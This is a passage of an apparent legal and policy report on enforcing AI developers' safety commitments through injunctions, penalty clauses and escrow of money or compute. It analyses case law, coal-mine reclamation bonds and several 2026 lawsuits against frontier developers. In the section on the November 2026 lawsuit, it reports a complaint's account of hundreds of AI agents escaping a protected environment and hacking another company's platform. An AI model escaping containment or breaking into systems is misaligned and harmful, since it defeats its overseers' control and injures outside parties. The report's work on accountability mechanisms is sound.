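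The court never ruled, so nobody knows whether it would have ordered Musk to buy. But Twitter could credibly ask for such an order, and its shareholders received the full price. Damages might have been worse for them. A Delaware judge indicated in 2023 that a target company generally could not recover the extra money its shareholders would have received, because the company had no right to it. As in *Beswick*, the party with the right to sue was not the one who had lost the money. Delaware's legislature changed the rule in 2024.

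Delaware courts usually honour these clauses, while judges elsewhere tend to treat them as evidence and decide for themselves. A developer and a testing body could use the same wording, which would help show that damages are inadequate and make the developer's later complaints of hardship less convincing, but would not make a vague promise definite. A merger is also a single transaction, so an order to complete one needs much less supervision than an order to run a laboratory carefully.

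### Interim orders, security and contempt

The testing body can't wait months for a trial if the developer plans to release its model on Friday. It would ask for a temporary restraining order, which lasts for days or weeks, and then a preliminary injunction, which usually lasts until the trial ends.

In *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008), environmental groups wanted to restrict the US Navy's use of sonar off California because it might injure whales. The Supreme Court held that a claimant seeking a preliminary injunction must show that irreparable harm is likely, not merely possible. The claimant must also show that it is likely to win the case, that the balance of hardships favours it and that an order would be in the public interest. A 1 in 10,000 chance of catastrophe is not likely harm in the ordinary sense, so the testing body should rely on a different irreparable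 harm, the loss of the evaluation, which is certain if the model comes out on Friday.

Judges deciding on interim orders consider the irreversible harm that a mistake could do to either side. *Irreparable Benefits* (2007) argues that they should also consider irreversible gains. If a judge wrongly allowed a developer to release its model, the developer might keep its new customers even if it lost at trial. Counting that gain could make an interim order blocking the release easier to justify.

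A claimant who obtains an interim order normally has to post security, a sum from which the court can compensate the other side if the order turns out to be wrong. At $9.5 million a day, a two-week delay would cost the developer about $133 million. A testing body with $2 million at stake could hardly post that much. Federal judges can require little or no security, and sometimes do so for nonprofits suing in the public interest. Government claimants are often exempt. Because a wrongly restrained defendant can usually recover no more than the security, a low figure leaves the developer with most of the risk of a mistake. The parties could agree on a figure in the contract, but a judge might not accept it.

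If the developer disobeys the order, a judge can find it in civil contempt and use daily fines or prison to force compliance. Criminal contempt punishes past disobedience. The order also binds the company's officers once they know about it. A daily fine below $9.5 million would leave the developer financially better off releasing the model.

Federal judges can impose very large fines, but the procedure may be slow. In 1994 the Supreme Court held that $52 million in fines against a miners' union for violating a complex injunction were criminal and required a jury trial. California's general contempt statute caps fines at $1,000 for each act. The more serious threat there is prison, normally for up to five days, or for as long as someone refuses to do a required act that they are still able to do. Few executives would risk prison to release a product six weeks early. But judges are reluctant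 to punish anyone who had a fair reason to doubt what an order required, so a vague promise remains hard to enforce even after a court has ordered a developer to keep it.

### Applying the tests to the four kinds of promise

Court orders are best suited to promises not to do something. A judge can forbid a release before a certain date without any expertise and with very little supervision of the developer, as in the pharmacy case. The developer's main argument against the order would be hardship. However, a court would probably not order Anthropic to keep its old promise to pause, because the judge would have to decide how much risk was acceptable.

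Many procedural commitments are also enforceable. A judge can order a developer to publish an overdue report and can then check that it has done so. She can judge whether the report is detailed enough only if the contract lists what it must contain. An order to admit evaluators needs more supervision, because the developer could withhold passwords or delay answering questions. But the evaluation ends after six weeks, and the parties can list the required forms of access beforehand.

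Resource commitments often last for years, so even one that states a number can be hard to enforce by court order. If OpenAI's 2023 promise of 20% of its computing power had been a contract, a judge might have heard repeated disputes over what counted as safety research. A promise to give a named outside group a fixed amount of computing time by a fixed date would be easier to enforce. If the promise were to pay that group a sum of money, a court would often just award the sum. But it might order specific performance, as in *Beswick*, if the group could not sue and the promisee had lost nothing.

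An outcome commitment is formally a promise to achieve a result, which Hoffmann thought easier to enforce than a promise to carry on an activity. His reasoning assumes that the judge can inspect the result, as she could a repaired wall, but nobody can inspect a level of catastrophic risk that way. A promise that a model will resist 95% of the attacks in a named test is clearer, but a judge can't make researchers succeed by ordering them to. She can forbid the model's release until it meets the target, which turns the outcome commitment into a prohibitory one.

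### Redrafting "deploy responsibly"

A promise that the developer "will deploy its models responsibly" gives a judge almost nothing to enforce. The developer and the testing body could replace it with this clause:

> The Developer shall not give anyone except the Tester access to a Covered Model until the Tester has had access to its final version for 42 consecutive days and has certified in writing that it passed every test in Schedule 1. A Covered Model is any model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The Developer shall give the Tester and the Trustee 60 days' written notice of each planned release. If a test becomes obsolete, the Panel may replace it. Nobody may waive or amend this clause without the Trustee's written consent.

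| What the judge needs to know | "Deploy responsibly" | Redrafted clause |
|---|---|---|
| Which act is a breach? | Unclear | Giving access to anyone except the Tester too early |
| Which models does the promise cover? | Unclear | Those above 10²⁶ operations |
| How long must the developer wait? | Unclear | At least 42 days, and until the model passes |
| Who decides whether a model has passed? | The developer | The Tester |
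| What happens if a test stops being useful? | The developer decides | The Panel can replace it |
| Who can excuse the developer? | Unclear | Nobody, without the Trustee's consent |

The judge needs to know only whether the Tester has signed a certificate, so she no longer has to understand biology or machine learning. Courts have long used certificates to check building work. The Panel addresses much of the concern that a court order would force a developer to run a useless test.

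The redrafted promise is also narrower. It does not cover a model trained with slightly fewer operations than the clause specifies, or a danger that nobody thought to list in Schedule 1. It also restricts access only for outsiders, so the developer could use the model in its own research. The parties could close some of these gaps by letting the Tester add tests, but a developer would be reluctant to give someone else that much control over its release date.

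### The holder who sells the order

A testing body that wins an order can still sell its consent to an early release, leaving outsiders with the extra risk. In the pharmacy case, Posner was not worried about shoppers who would have preferred the discount chain, because the more they spent there, the more rent the chain could pay, and the more Sara Creek could offer Walgreen to give up the injunction. The price of consent would not similarly protect people whom an AI model might injure, because their expected losses don't reduce what the developer will offer or increase what the testing body will demand.

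The Sheffield supermarket's neighbours had a similar problem. They benefited from the customers it attracted, but Argyll had promised them nothing, and the landlord could have released Argyll from the lease without asking them. Lord Reid explained in *Beswick* that a promisee in Peter Beswick's position can release the promisor at any time, unless he holds the promise on trust for the person it benefits. Beswick's widow was safe from such a release because she controlled his estate and was also the person entitled to the money.

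A trust could protect outsiders too. If the testing body held the promise as a trustee for the public, it would break its legal duty by selling its consent for private gain. If the trust were charitable, the state attorney general could intervene. The contract could instead require a second organisation's consent, as the redrafted clause does, or a judge's approval, which American courts already require for class action settlements. Sending any payment to a public fund would also reduce the temptation to sell.

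These restrictions might make a judge more willing to grant the order. Justice Kennedy, in a separate opinion in the eBay case, warned that some patent owners use injunctions mainly to extract exorbitant fees. Hoffmann objected that the supermarket's landlord could have charged far more for a release than it lost from the closure. This criticism largely doesn't apply to a holder that cannot keep the money. Such a holder also has less reason to spend money on a lawsuit, so the contract should make the developer pay the holder's legal costs if the developer loses.

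### The November 2026 lawsuit

The four nonprofits that sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX in San Francisco on 12 November 2026 are asking the court to stop the companies from developing or deploying any system more capable than their best ones on the day of filing. That order would be far broader than one to delay a release. According to EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026), the nonprofits also want to stop the companies from letting AI systems independently conduct or direct research into more capable systems.

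The nonprofits rely on California's Unfair Competition Law, which lets courts forbid unlawful or unfair business practices. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists five practices the nonprofits consider unlawful. Two concern development: letting AI systems improve themselves in repeated cycles, and trying to build AI that matches or surpasses human intelligence. The other three concern releasing systems that could cause a catastrophe, break into other people's computers or escape their developers' control.

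The nonprofits also argue that this conduct is a public nuisance, meaning that it endangers public health or interferes with the use of property. The complaint filed by Platkin LLP begins with an incident in July 2026, when hundreds of AI agents escaped a protected environment at OpenAI and hacked another company's platform. Bot Mutiny reported that, as of 13 November, no court had ruled on the claims and no defendant had filed a response.

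Private claimants can sue under this law only if they have lost money or property. The nonprofits say they had to divert resources from other work to deal with the threat from AI, according to ABC News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026). That may be enough, since the California Supreme Court accepted a similar argument from a doctors' association in 2023.

The nonprofits quote Amodei and other executives as evidence that the technology is dangerous, but they do not claim that the companies promised to stop. The judge would therefore have to decide how much risk five companies may impose on everyone else, whereas a judge enforcing the six-week evaluation would only have to hold the developer to a wait it had accepted. An order might also be hard to apply, because a new model can be better at mathematics and worse at something else, and the parties could then dispute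 whether it is "more capable". California courts sometimes refuse injunctions under this law that would require the courts to do a regulator's job. An appeals court refused one for that reason in 2007, in a case about nurse staffing in care homes.

Even so, if the developers settled the suit by agreeing to specific tests or delays, the court could include those terms in an order and punish breaches as contempt.

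State officials have asked for similarly broad orders. Eight states that sued OpenAI in October want the courts to bar it from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure they are aligned with human values, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). Without a test for alignment, neither OpenAI nor a judge could easily tell whether the company had met that condition.

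### Courts and release dates

Ordinary litigation is much slower than AI development. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, GPT-5.1 that November and GPT-5.2 in December. In *Walgreen Co. v. Sara Creek Property Co.* (1991), Walgreen sued in February 1991, and the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Wisconsin ruled at the end of September. The supermarket's landlord got a trial about ten weeks after suing because nobody disputed the facts, but the final ruling took another 21 months. Musk's case against OpenAI also took 21 months to reach a verdict. The Delaware court planned to try Twitter's claim within about 14 weeks, which is very fast for a $44 billion dispute.

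Interim orders can come much sooner. A judge can grant a temporary restraining order on the day the claimant asks for it. In federal court, an order made without hearing the other side lasts up to 14 days, and the judge can usually extend it once for the same period. With the extension, the order could cover four of the six weeks promised for the evaluation and give the judge time to consider a preliminary injunction.

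Courts take longer to decide a broad request. On 28 September 2026, Florida asked a state court in Highlands County for a temporary injunction to stop OpenAI from building new models without independent guardrails (Stan, *Stop calling it safe*, 2026). The motion was still pending in mid-November, more than six weeks later, according to Claims Journal. After the filing, OpenAI said it had paused training its most capable models until it had more safeguards, though it is unclear whether Florida's request influenced that decision.

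A court would be more likely to act in time if the developer had to announce each release in advance. With 60 days' notice, a testing body could go to court before the evaluation was due to start. The parties could also agree to use an emergency arbitrator, a private judge who handles urgent requests before the main case begins. International Chamber of Commerce rules normally require emergency arbitrators to rule within 15 days of receiving the file. However, only a court could punish a developer that ignored the ruling.

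Promises about a developer's internal work are harder to enforce in time because outsiders may not know that a breach is coming. Amodei's commitment to wait 14 days before using a new model in research is precise enough for a judge to enforce, but the two weeks could easily pass before anyone outside Anthropic learned that the model existed.

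## Penalty clauses

A court order can't prevent a breach that nobody discovers in time. The threat of a large payment might, because a developer that expects to get away with the breach still has to consider the risk of paying. The parties can fix the payment in their contract. Courts enforce a payment that is a reasonable estimate of the loss, which lawyers call liquidated damages. But common law courts generally refuse to enforce a penalty clause, which sets the payment well above any reasonable estimate in order to deter a breach.

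### How large the payment has to be

Let G be the developer's gain from a breach, P the agreed payment, and p the chance that the developer ends up paying it. A breach brings in G and costs p × P on average, so P must exceed G / p for the breach to lose money on average.

In the release-delay example, G is $400 million. Suppose the developer could earn this by secretly giving selected customers early access to the model. The testing body has an even chance of finding out, and then an even chance of persuading a court to enforce the clause. That makes p one in four, so the payment must exceed $1.6 billion.

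| Chance that the developer pays | Payment must exceed | Multiple of the testing body's $2 million loss |
|---|---|---|
| Certain | $400 million | 200 |
| 1 in 2 | $800 million | 400 |
| 1 in 4 | $1.6 billion | 800 |
| 1 in 10 | $4 billion | 2,000 |
| 1 in 100 | $40 billion | 20,000 |

The formula assumes that the developer cares only about money and can pay the penalty. A company with Anthropic's $131 billion could pay any of these sums, but a start-up could not. Deterring a developer takes a smaller penalty if it worries about its reputation and a larger one if it badly wants to be first.

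A larger payment can deter less, because a court is less likely to enforce it. If a breach is public, the only uncertainty is whether the court will enforce the clause. A $500 million clause with a 90% chance of being enforced would then cost the developer $450 million on average, which is enough to deter it. A $1.6 billion clause with a 20% chance would cost it only $320 million on average.

Even an enforceable penalty would not guarantee that the evaluation takes place. Mahoney treats a punitive payment as a property rule, like an injunction, which means the testing body could sell the developer a waiver. The clause therefore needs the same protection against a sale as a court order does.

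### The American rule

The rule against penalties began with bonds, which were sealed promises to pay a fixed sum unless the signer did something else, such as repay a debt. By the early sixteenth century, people were using bonds to claim much more than they had lost. In *Cavendish Square Holding BV v Talal El Makdessi*, the leading English judgment, Neuberger and Sumption (2015) wrote that the Court of Chancery responded by limiting claimants to their real losses. The two judges doubted that courts would invent the rule today.

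Section 356 of the *Restatement (Second) of Contracts* allows an agreed sum only if it is reasonable in light of the anticipated or actual loss and the difficulty of proving that loss. The Washington Court of Appeals (1989) noted that this wording was chosen to match section 2-718 of the Uniform Commercial Code. If the sum is unreasonably large, the claimant normally has to prove its loss as if the clause did not exist. The testing body would then recover $2 million instead of $1.6 billion.

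California law is somewhat more favorable to agreed sums. In a commercial contract, the state's Civil Code presumes that such a sum is valid unless the party resisting it shows that it was unreasonable when the parties signed. But in *Ridgley v. Topa Thrift & Loan* (1998), the California Supreme Court said that the sum must bear a reasonable relationship to the range of harm the parties could have anticipated. The testing body could argue that six weeks of lost access are hard to value, which might justify several times its $2 million, but its own losses could hardly justify 800 times the $2 million.

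A New York case shows how the rule can defeat a promise meant to protect the public. The City of Rye let builders occupy six finished apartment buildings only after they posted a $100,000 bond and agreed to pay $200 for each day they were late completing six more. They were over 500 days late. Breitel (1974), in *City of Rye v. Public Service Mutual Insurance*, refused to let the city collect because its most serious disappointments were "not pecuniary in nature" and it had shown no financial loss near the agreed sum. Breitel also worried that officials could abuse builders who depended on them for permits, though he accepted that a statute could authorise such bonds.

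A testing body would run into the same difficulty, because it has little financial loss of its own to justify a large payment.

### Legitimate interests in England

English courts now apply the test in *Cavendish*, under which a payment for breach is a penalty if it is "out of all proportion to any legitimate interest of the innocent party" in performance. That interest can go beyond compensation, so a clause may aim to deter a breach, but not simply to punish it.

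In the first of two appeals that the court decided together, Talal Makdessi had sold a controlling stake in his Middle Eastern advertising group and promised not to compete with it. If he broke that promise, he would lose the remaining instalments of the price and have to sell his other shares cheaply. Experienced lawyers had negotiated these terms for six months, and the court upheld them. Neuberger and Sumption wrote that parties to such a negotiation are presumably the best judges of what is legitimate. That reasoning would help a testing body enforce similar terms against a developer if the two had bargained on roughly equal terms.

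The second appeal concerned Barry Beavis, who stayed too long in a free car park and received an £85 charge from ParkingEye, the company that ran it. ParkingEye had lost nothing, because these charges were its income. But the charge kept spaces available for shoppers, and the court took into account the interests of the shops, their customers and the public. It upheld the charge, adding that ParkingEye could not charge any amount it liked.

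This reasoning suggests that protecting outsiders can be a legitimate interest. Summers (2016), in *Unresolved issues in the law on penalties*, reads the car park decision as allowing courts to consider third parties and even society as a whole. If the added risk is 1 in 10,000, outsiders' expected loss is $1 billion, and a $1.6 billion payment does not look wildly disproportionate. If the added risk is 1 in 1 million, the payment is 160 times their expected loss. The judge still needs to estimate the risk, but a rough estimate may be enough because the test only rules out gross disproportion.

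It is unclear how far judges would take this. The shops had an obvious connection with the car park, but most people an AI model could harm have no connection with the testing body. The judges also compared the £85 with charges elsewhere, and there is no customary charge for skipping an AI safety evaluation. Summers notes a long-standing concern that courts are poorly suited to deciding what benefits the community.

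Other common law courts have moved in a similar direction. The New Zealand Supreme Court (2020) upheld a clause that made a landlord cover a preschool's obligations under its lease, including rent, after the landlord missed the deadline for providing a promised second lift. American courts have not adopted the English test, and the City of Rye case conflicts with it.

### Reducing a penalty instead of striking it out

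Civil law systems generally enforce penalties but let judges reduce them. Under article 1231-5 of the French Civil Code, a judge can lower a penalty that is manifestly excessive or raise one that is absurdly small, and the parties cannot exclude this power. Section 343 of the German Civil Code also permits reductions, but it requires the judge to consider every legitimate interest of the promisee, not just its financial interest. A court could therefore consider a testing body's interest in preventing disasters. Under German commercial law, a merchant that promised a penalty in the course of its business cannot get a reduction under section 343, though courts can still strike out excessive penalties in standard terms.

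This makes a large penalty less risky for the testing body. Suppose the developer has clearly broken its promise and there is an even chance that the judge will find $1.6 billion excessive. If the judge would then strike out the clause, the testing body would get only its $2 million in that case, and the average award would be about $801 million. If the judge would instead reduce the payment to $600 million, the average would be $1.1 billion. English courts cannot reduce a penalty in this way. Summers points out that this all-or-nothing effect may make them more reluctant to find that a clause is a penalty.

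### What a penalty tells the promisee

Posner (1985) gave some of the best arguments for enforcing penalty clauses in *Lake River Corp. v. Carborundum Co.*, although he refused to enforce the one in that case. Carborundum, which made an abrasive powder for steelmakers, promised to send Lake River at least 22,500 tons for bagging over three years, or to pay the bagging price for any shortfall. Demand for steel collapsed, and Carborundum sent only 12,000 tons. Lake River claimed the remaining $241,000, although it had saved most of the cost of bagging the missing powder. Posner calculated that the clause would leave Lake River with a gain of $260,000, compared with the $107,000 it would have made if Carborundum had kept its promise, which made the clause a penalty under Illinois law.

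But Posner doubted that the law was sensible. A company that agrees to pay heavily for a breach makes its promise more credible, and some worthwhile contracts might never be made without that assurance. He acknowledged that a penalty can prevent an efficient breach, but the parties can weigh that risk before they sign, and he found it odd for judges to show "parental solicitude for large corporations".

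Suppose a bank offers $100 million for access to a model, under a contract with a $1.6 billion penalty, but can't tell a careful developer from a careless one. The careful developer has a 1% chance of having to pay the penalty, and the careless one has a 10% chance. The average penalty is therefore $16 million for the careful developer and $160 million for the careless one, so only the careful developer would accept the contract, which lets the bank tell them apart without inspecting either.

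Goetz and Scott made a different case for enforcement in *Liquidated Damages, Penalties and the Just Compensation Principle* (1977). Some promisees value performance far more than the market does, and a court would not compensate them for the difference. An agreed sum works like insurance against that loss, and the promisor may be the cheapest insurer, since it can prevent the breach. Goetz and Scott would enforce the sum unless the bargaining was unfair. Ulen similarly favours enforcing any agreed remedy that did not result from fraud, duress or coercion. A testing body that values those six weeks for more than its fees is the kind of promisee Goetz and Scott describe.

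Aghion and Hermalin replied in *Legal Restrictions on Private Contracts Can Enhance Efficiency* (1990) that signals can be wasteful. In their model, an entrepreneur knows more about a project than the investor does. Entrepreneurs with good projects promise large payments if they fail, to distinguish themselves from those with bad projects, and so take on too much risk. If most projects are good, everyone may do better when the law forbids such promises. The careful AI developer could face the same pressure. It would look careless if it refused the clause, but if it accepts, an employee's mistake might cost it $1.6 billion, so it may hold idle cash or buy expensive insurance.

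The signalling argument shows that a limit on penalties can help, but not that the common law puts the limit in the right place. Courts compare the payment with the promisee's loss or interest, which is a poor guide to whether the signal is worth its cost. The signal from a safety promise is also useful to legislators, rival developers and the public, none of whom pay for it, so a costly signal is easier to justify than in an ordinary sale.

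### Does a stated price invite breach?

A fixed payment might make a broken promise seem like a purchase. In *A Fine Is a Price*, Gneezy and Rustichini (2000) studied parents who collected their children late from ten private day-care centres in Haifa. They recorded late arrivals for four weeks before six of the centres introduced a fine of 10 shekels per child, under $3 at the time, for parents more than ten minutes late. The monthly fee was about 1,400 shekels. Late arrivals at those six centres roughly doubled over the following weeks, while the other four saw no such change. The six centres dropped the fine at the start of week 17, but lateness stayed at its new level until the study ended in week 20.

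Before the fine, parents may have felt guilty about keeping a teacher waiting or feared some worse consequence. They learned from the fine that lateness cost 10 shekels, and removing the fine did not bring back the guilt or the fear.

Wilkinson-Ryan found something similar for contracts in *Do Liquidated Damages Encourage Breach?* (2010). In online experiments, she asked people to imagine they could profit by breaking a contract they had made. Those whose contract specified the damages were more willing to breach than those whose contract did not, even when breach would cost them the same. An agreed sum seems to make people feel that the other side has already accepted the possibility of a breach.

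Neither study tested a large company. A developer's lawyers would estimate the cost of a breach whether or not the contract stated it, so the board may learn little from a penalty clause. But companies also depend on employees' consciences, and an engineer who would protest a broken promise might not object to a fee that the contract provides for.

The day-care fine was also tiny compared with the value of an extra half-hour to a busy parent. A payment above G/p would leave the developer worse off on average, even if it felt comfortable about the breach. The experiments are therefore stronger evidence against payments that are too small than against payments above G/p. If the contract charged $10 million for skipping the whole evaluation, the developer could buy six weeks for about what one day is worth to it, and might feel entitled to do so.

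The contract can say that payment does not excuse the developer from performing. American courts can order performance even if the contract also fixes damages, so the testing body could ask for an injunction before the release and claim the payment only if that failed.

### Drafting around the rule

A contract can avoid the penalty rule by making early release an option instead of a breach. The developer would have no duty to wait but would owe a fee if it released the model within six weeks. In English law, the rule applies only to payments for breach, so it would not cover a genuine option. But Neuberger and Sumption stress that courts look at the substance of a term, not its label, and a fee nobody would choose to pay looks like a disguised penalty. The option also has a serious drawback for safety, because the developer would have promised only to wait or pay, so the testing body could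 no longer ask a court to stop the release.

The parties could instead reward the developer for waiting, for example with a final instalment that it earns only after the evaluation. The forfeited instalments in Makdessi came close to this. Such a reward could work for a customer that already pays a developer large sums, but few promisees could offer enough to match a $400 million gain.

Graduated payments are less likely to be struck down than a single sum. In *Xco International Inc. v. Pacific Scientific Company* (Posner, 2004), the buyer of some patents had stopped paying the fees that kept them in force. The contract required $100,000 for each year until the last patent was due to expire, a total of $600,000. Posner upheld the clause because the payment rose with the seriousness of the breach, and observed that most clauses courts strike down charge the same amount for any breach. He also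 put the burden of proof on the company resisting payment.

An evaluation contract could require the developer to pay $10 million for each of the 42 days missed and much less for a late report. If payment were certain, the $420 million total would slightly exceed the developer's gain. The contract should record why the amount is justified, as Clarkslegal's *The reformulated penalty rule* advises. An estimate of outsiders' expected losses, written before any dispute, would be useful evidence in England, but in America it might help the developer argue that the payment has little to do with the testing body's own loss.

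Choosing English or German law might help, but an American court can refuse to apply foreign law that conflicts with a fundamental policy of the state most closely concerned. According to Summers, English law may also permit a clause requiring the developer to give up its profit from the breach. The amount owed would follow G automatically, but the clause would have the same weaknesses as court-ordered disgorgement.

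A bank could also promise to pay the testing body as soon as that body certifies a breach. Bracewell (2026) reported an English ruling that a contractor trying to block such a payment must clearly show that the contract forbids it, and advised contractors not to rely on penalty arguments. Like handing over assets in advance, this method has the advantage that the developer would have to sue to get its money back. A legislature could authorise the payment, as Breitel suggested, or set its own fines, though these often have a cap.

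### Who should receive the money

A testing body that keeps the whole payment might hope for a breach, as it might under disgorgement. It could write confusing rules about access, or fail to warn of a breach it expected. ParkingEye had a similar incentive, since it earned money only from drivers who broke the rules. A rival developer would be an even worse recipient, because it would profit from both the payment and the harm to its competitor.

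The contract could send most of the money to a public fund, but the testing body should keep a small share so that it has a reason to sue. If a lawsuit costs $5 million and has an even chance of success, the testing body needs a share of just over $10 million, less than 1% of the payment. However, an American court might regard money paid to the fund as a fine, because it does not compensate the promisee.

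A small share also makes the testing body cheap to buy off. The developer could offer it $15 million to drop the claim, which is more than it would receive by winning, and the fund would lose nearly $1.6 billion. The contract should therefore require the fund's consent to any settlement and let the fund sue if the testing body does not.

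## Compute, money and other assets held in escrow

With escrow, a developer hands an asset to a third party in advance, and the third party returns it only if the developer keeps its promise. The asset could be money, a model's weights or compute (the chips that developers use to train and run their models). If the developer breaks the promise, it loses the asset without a court judgment and has to sue to get it back. Under a penalty clause, by contrast, the developer keeps the money until someone proves a breach in court.

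### Source code and coal mines

A bank that licenses software usually gets only a version that its computers can run. It would need the source code to repair the program, but the supplier keeps that secret. Under an escrow agreement, the supplier deposits a copy of the code with a specialised agent and updates the copy whenever the program changes. The contract lists the events that entitle the bank to the copy, typically the supplier's bankruptcy or its failure to maintain the software.

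If the bank believes one of these events has happened, it notifies the agent, who informs the supplier. The supplier has a short period to object, often about ten working days. If it doesn't object, the agent hands over the code; otherwise, the agent keeps the code until an arbitrator or court settles the dispute. Once it has the code, the bank can maintain the program itself, provided the copy is complete and the bank can find engineers who understand it.

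American coal companies put up money instead. Federal law requires them to restore the land they mine, and *Coal Mine Reclamation* (2018), a report by the US Congress's audit office, GAO, describes how regulators secure that obligation. Before mining starts, the company submits a restoration plan, the regulator estimates what the work will cost, and the company posts a bond for that amount. Inspectors visit regularly, and the regulator can adjust the bond as costs change. The company must eventually show that new vegetation has survived for five years, or ten in dry areas. If it doesn't restore the land, the regulator takes the bond and spends the money on the work. A bond like this would have helped the Peevyhouses because its size depends on the cost of restoration, not the farm's market value.

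The bonds have often been too small. Between July 2007 and June 2016, companies forfeited more than 450 bonds. The money covered the required work in about 52% of cases and fell short in 22%, while regulators had not yet determined whether it would be enough in the other 26%. These figures exclude states' bond pools, in which companies post less than the full cost and pay into a shared fund. They also don't show how large the shortfalls were. In Kentucky, bonds forfeited in 2016 after mines shut early covered only about half the future cost, according to a federal review cited in DeSmog's *US Coal Hasn’t Set Aside Enough Money to Clean up its Mines* (2018). Appalachian Voices, an environmental group, estimated the outstanding cost in seven eastern states at $7.5 billion to $9.8 billion, compared with about $3.8 billion in bonds, though solvent companies should pay for some of that work.

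GAO found that the shortfalls arose partly because some companies departed from the mining plan on which the regulator had based its estimate. Others caused lasting water pollution, which the bonds did not cover because regulators are not allowed to approve a mine they expect to cause it. An AI developer's safety deposit could fall short in the same way if its size were based on the assumption that the developer's safeguards would work.

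Some states also accepted "self-bonds", in which a company promises to pay from its own funds. Three of the largest American coal companies went bankrupt in 2015 and 2016 with about $2 billion in self-bonds. In 2015 Wyoming ordered one company to replace a $411 million self-bond, but the company entered bankruptcy without doing so. The state let it keep mining, reasoning that the company would then be more likely to pay for restoring the land. Wyoming also agreed not to enforce the order for the time being, in return for a $61 million priority claim if the company was liquidated. The company replaced the bond about 17 months after the order.

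Even a good bond is of little use if nobody acts on a breach. Ward (2026) reported in *Hundreds of nonoperating Appalachian coal mines sit uncleaned* that hundreds of mines had produced no coal for years and still awaited legally required restoration. The federal agency responsible for them is severely short of staff, according to ABC News' *Hundreds of mines sit abandoned as overseeing agency faces staff shortages* (2026).

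### A design for compute escrow

Nobody seems to have published a design for using compute escrow to enforce safety promises. This report's design combines parts of source-code escrow and mining bonds. The contract must specify who controls access to the chips, which event releases or forfeits them, who verifies that event, and who decides disputes.

An independent trustee should control access to computing power. Developers rent many of their chips from cloud companies, which could easily cut them off, but Amazon and Google have invested in Anthropic, and Microsoft in OpenAI, so they may be reluctant to do so. The cloud company could agree to follow the trustee's instructions, much as a bank may agree to follow a lender's instructions about a borrower's account.

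What happens to the deposit should depend on an event the trustee can check without judging how dangerous a model is. For example, the contract could make the developer lose the deposit unless a signed certificate arrives by a certain date. A verifier who wanted to protect the developer would then have to sign a false statement, whereas under most mining bonds a regulator can protect a company by doing nothing.

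Outside testers could verify the event that triggers the escrow terms. In November 2026, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce would assess its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. The arrangements include rules on disputes, conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods. These assessors don't control any of OpenAI's assets, but similar groups could certify to a trustee that the event had occurred.

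A panel of arbitrators could decide disputes within, say, ten days. The trustee would keep control in the meantime, as a source-code escrow agent does, so the developer would have a reason to resolve the dispute quickly.

A trustee could use its control over the chips in three ways:

| Use of the chips | What the trustee does | When its control ends | Promises it suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reserved for safety work | Gives computing time only to safety researchers | When they have received the promised amount | Resource commitments |
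| Forfeited on breach | Lets the developer use the chips, but takes them if it breaches | When the developer has kept its promise | Any promise a verifier can check |
| Locked | Blocks training | When the developer meets the stated condition | Prohibitory commitments |

### Chips reserved for safety work

OpenAI's 2023 promise of computing power for aligning AI systems much smarter than people shows how a resource commitment can fail without a trustee. OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* pledged 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then, to be used over four years, with a new Superalignment team leading the work. Half a dozen people familiar with the team, cited in Kahn (2024), *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to combat the most dangerous*, said it never received anything close to that share. The team got its chips through the company's ordinary quarterly budget,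 and executives routinely refused its requests for more. OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024, less than a year after announcing it.

It is harder to say whether OpenAI broke its promise. One of Kahn's sources said there had never been a clear method for calculating the 20%. It could have meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or very little until the final year. OpenAI told US senators in 2024 that the pledge had always covered safety work across the company and that OpenAI was still keeping it. The original announcement said that many teams would contribute, but only to aligning superintelligence, which is narrower than safety in general. The four years don't end until July 2027, so on the most generous reading OpenAI still has time.

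Suppose a developer with 50,000 chips makes the same promise. If the promise means 20% of the chips for four years, researchers should get 10,000 chips, or about 350 million chip-hours. If it means 5%, they should get 2,500 chips, or about 88 million chip-hours. An escrow contract would have to state how much computing was promised. At 20%, the trustee would give the researchers about 22 million chip-hours each quarter, and no executive could refuse them. If the developer disbanded its safety team, the trustee could offer the remaining time to researchers elsewhere.

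The contract would also need to define safety work. In August 2026 OpenAI introduced a monitoring system that adds about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. Monitoring is useful, but a developer that could count it towards a pledge like the one from 2023 might do no new alignment research. Escrow also can't secure good researchers, and reserved chips achieve little without them, just as source code does without engineers.

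### Money or chips forfeited on breach

A deposit only has to be large enough to make a breach unprofitable. In the release-delay example, a secret early release earns the developer $400 million. A testing body that relies on a penalty clause has a 50% chance of discovering the release and, if it does, a 50% chance of winning in court. Escrow doesn't make the breach easier to discover, but the trustee can keep the deposit without going to court first.

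| Arrangement | Chance that a developer in breach loses the money | Amount must exceed |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty clause, secret breach | 1 in 4 | $1.6 billion |
| Escrow, secret breach, with a 1 in 5 chance that the developer later wins the deposit back | 2 in 5 | $1 billion |
| Escrow, secret breach, no chance of winning it back | 1 in 2 | $800 million |
| Escrow, public breach, no chance of winning it back | Certain | $400 million |

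A developer that keeps its promise loses only the use of the money while it is on deposit. If the developer could earn 10% a year by investing in its own business and the deposit earns 4%, a $1 billion deposit costs it about $7 million over six weeks. If the trustee keeps the money for a year, to allow time to discover a secret breach, the cost rises to $60 million.

Chips make a worse deposit than money. A $1 billion deposit would require 25,000 chips at $40,000 each. If each chip could otherwise earn $2 an hour, leaving them all idle for six weeks would lose about $50 million in revenue, so the developer should be able to keep using them unless it breaches its commitments.

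Chips also lose value as better ones appear. If their price fell by 30% in a year, a $1 billion deposit would then be worth $700 million. The contract could require the developer to add more, but the developer might not comply. GAO reports that Utah's regulator asked a coal company for another $195,000 after the company had stopped mining and filed for bankruptcy, and never received the money. Prices could also rise. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel has argued that compute might become ten or more times as expensive in the coming years, according to the newsletter of Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark. A cash deposit avoids this uncertainty, and a developer that forfeits chips can often rent replacements anyway.

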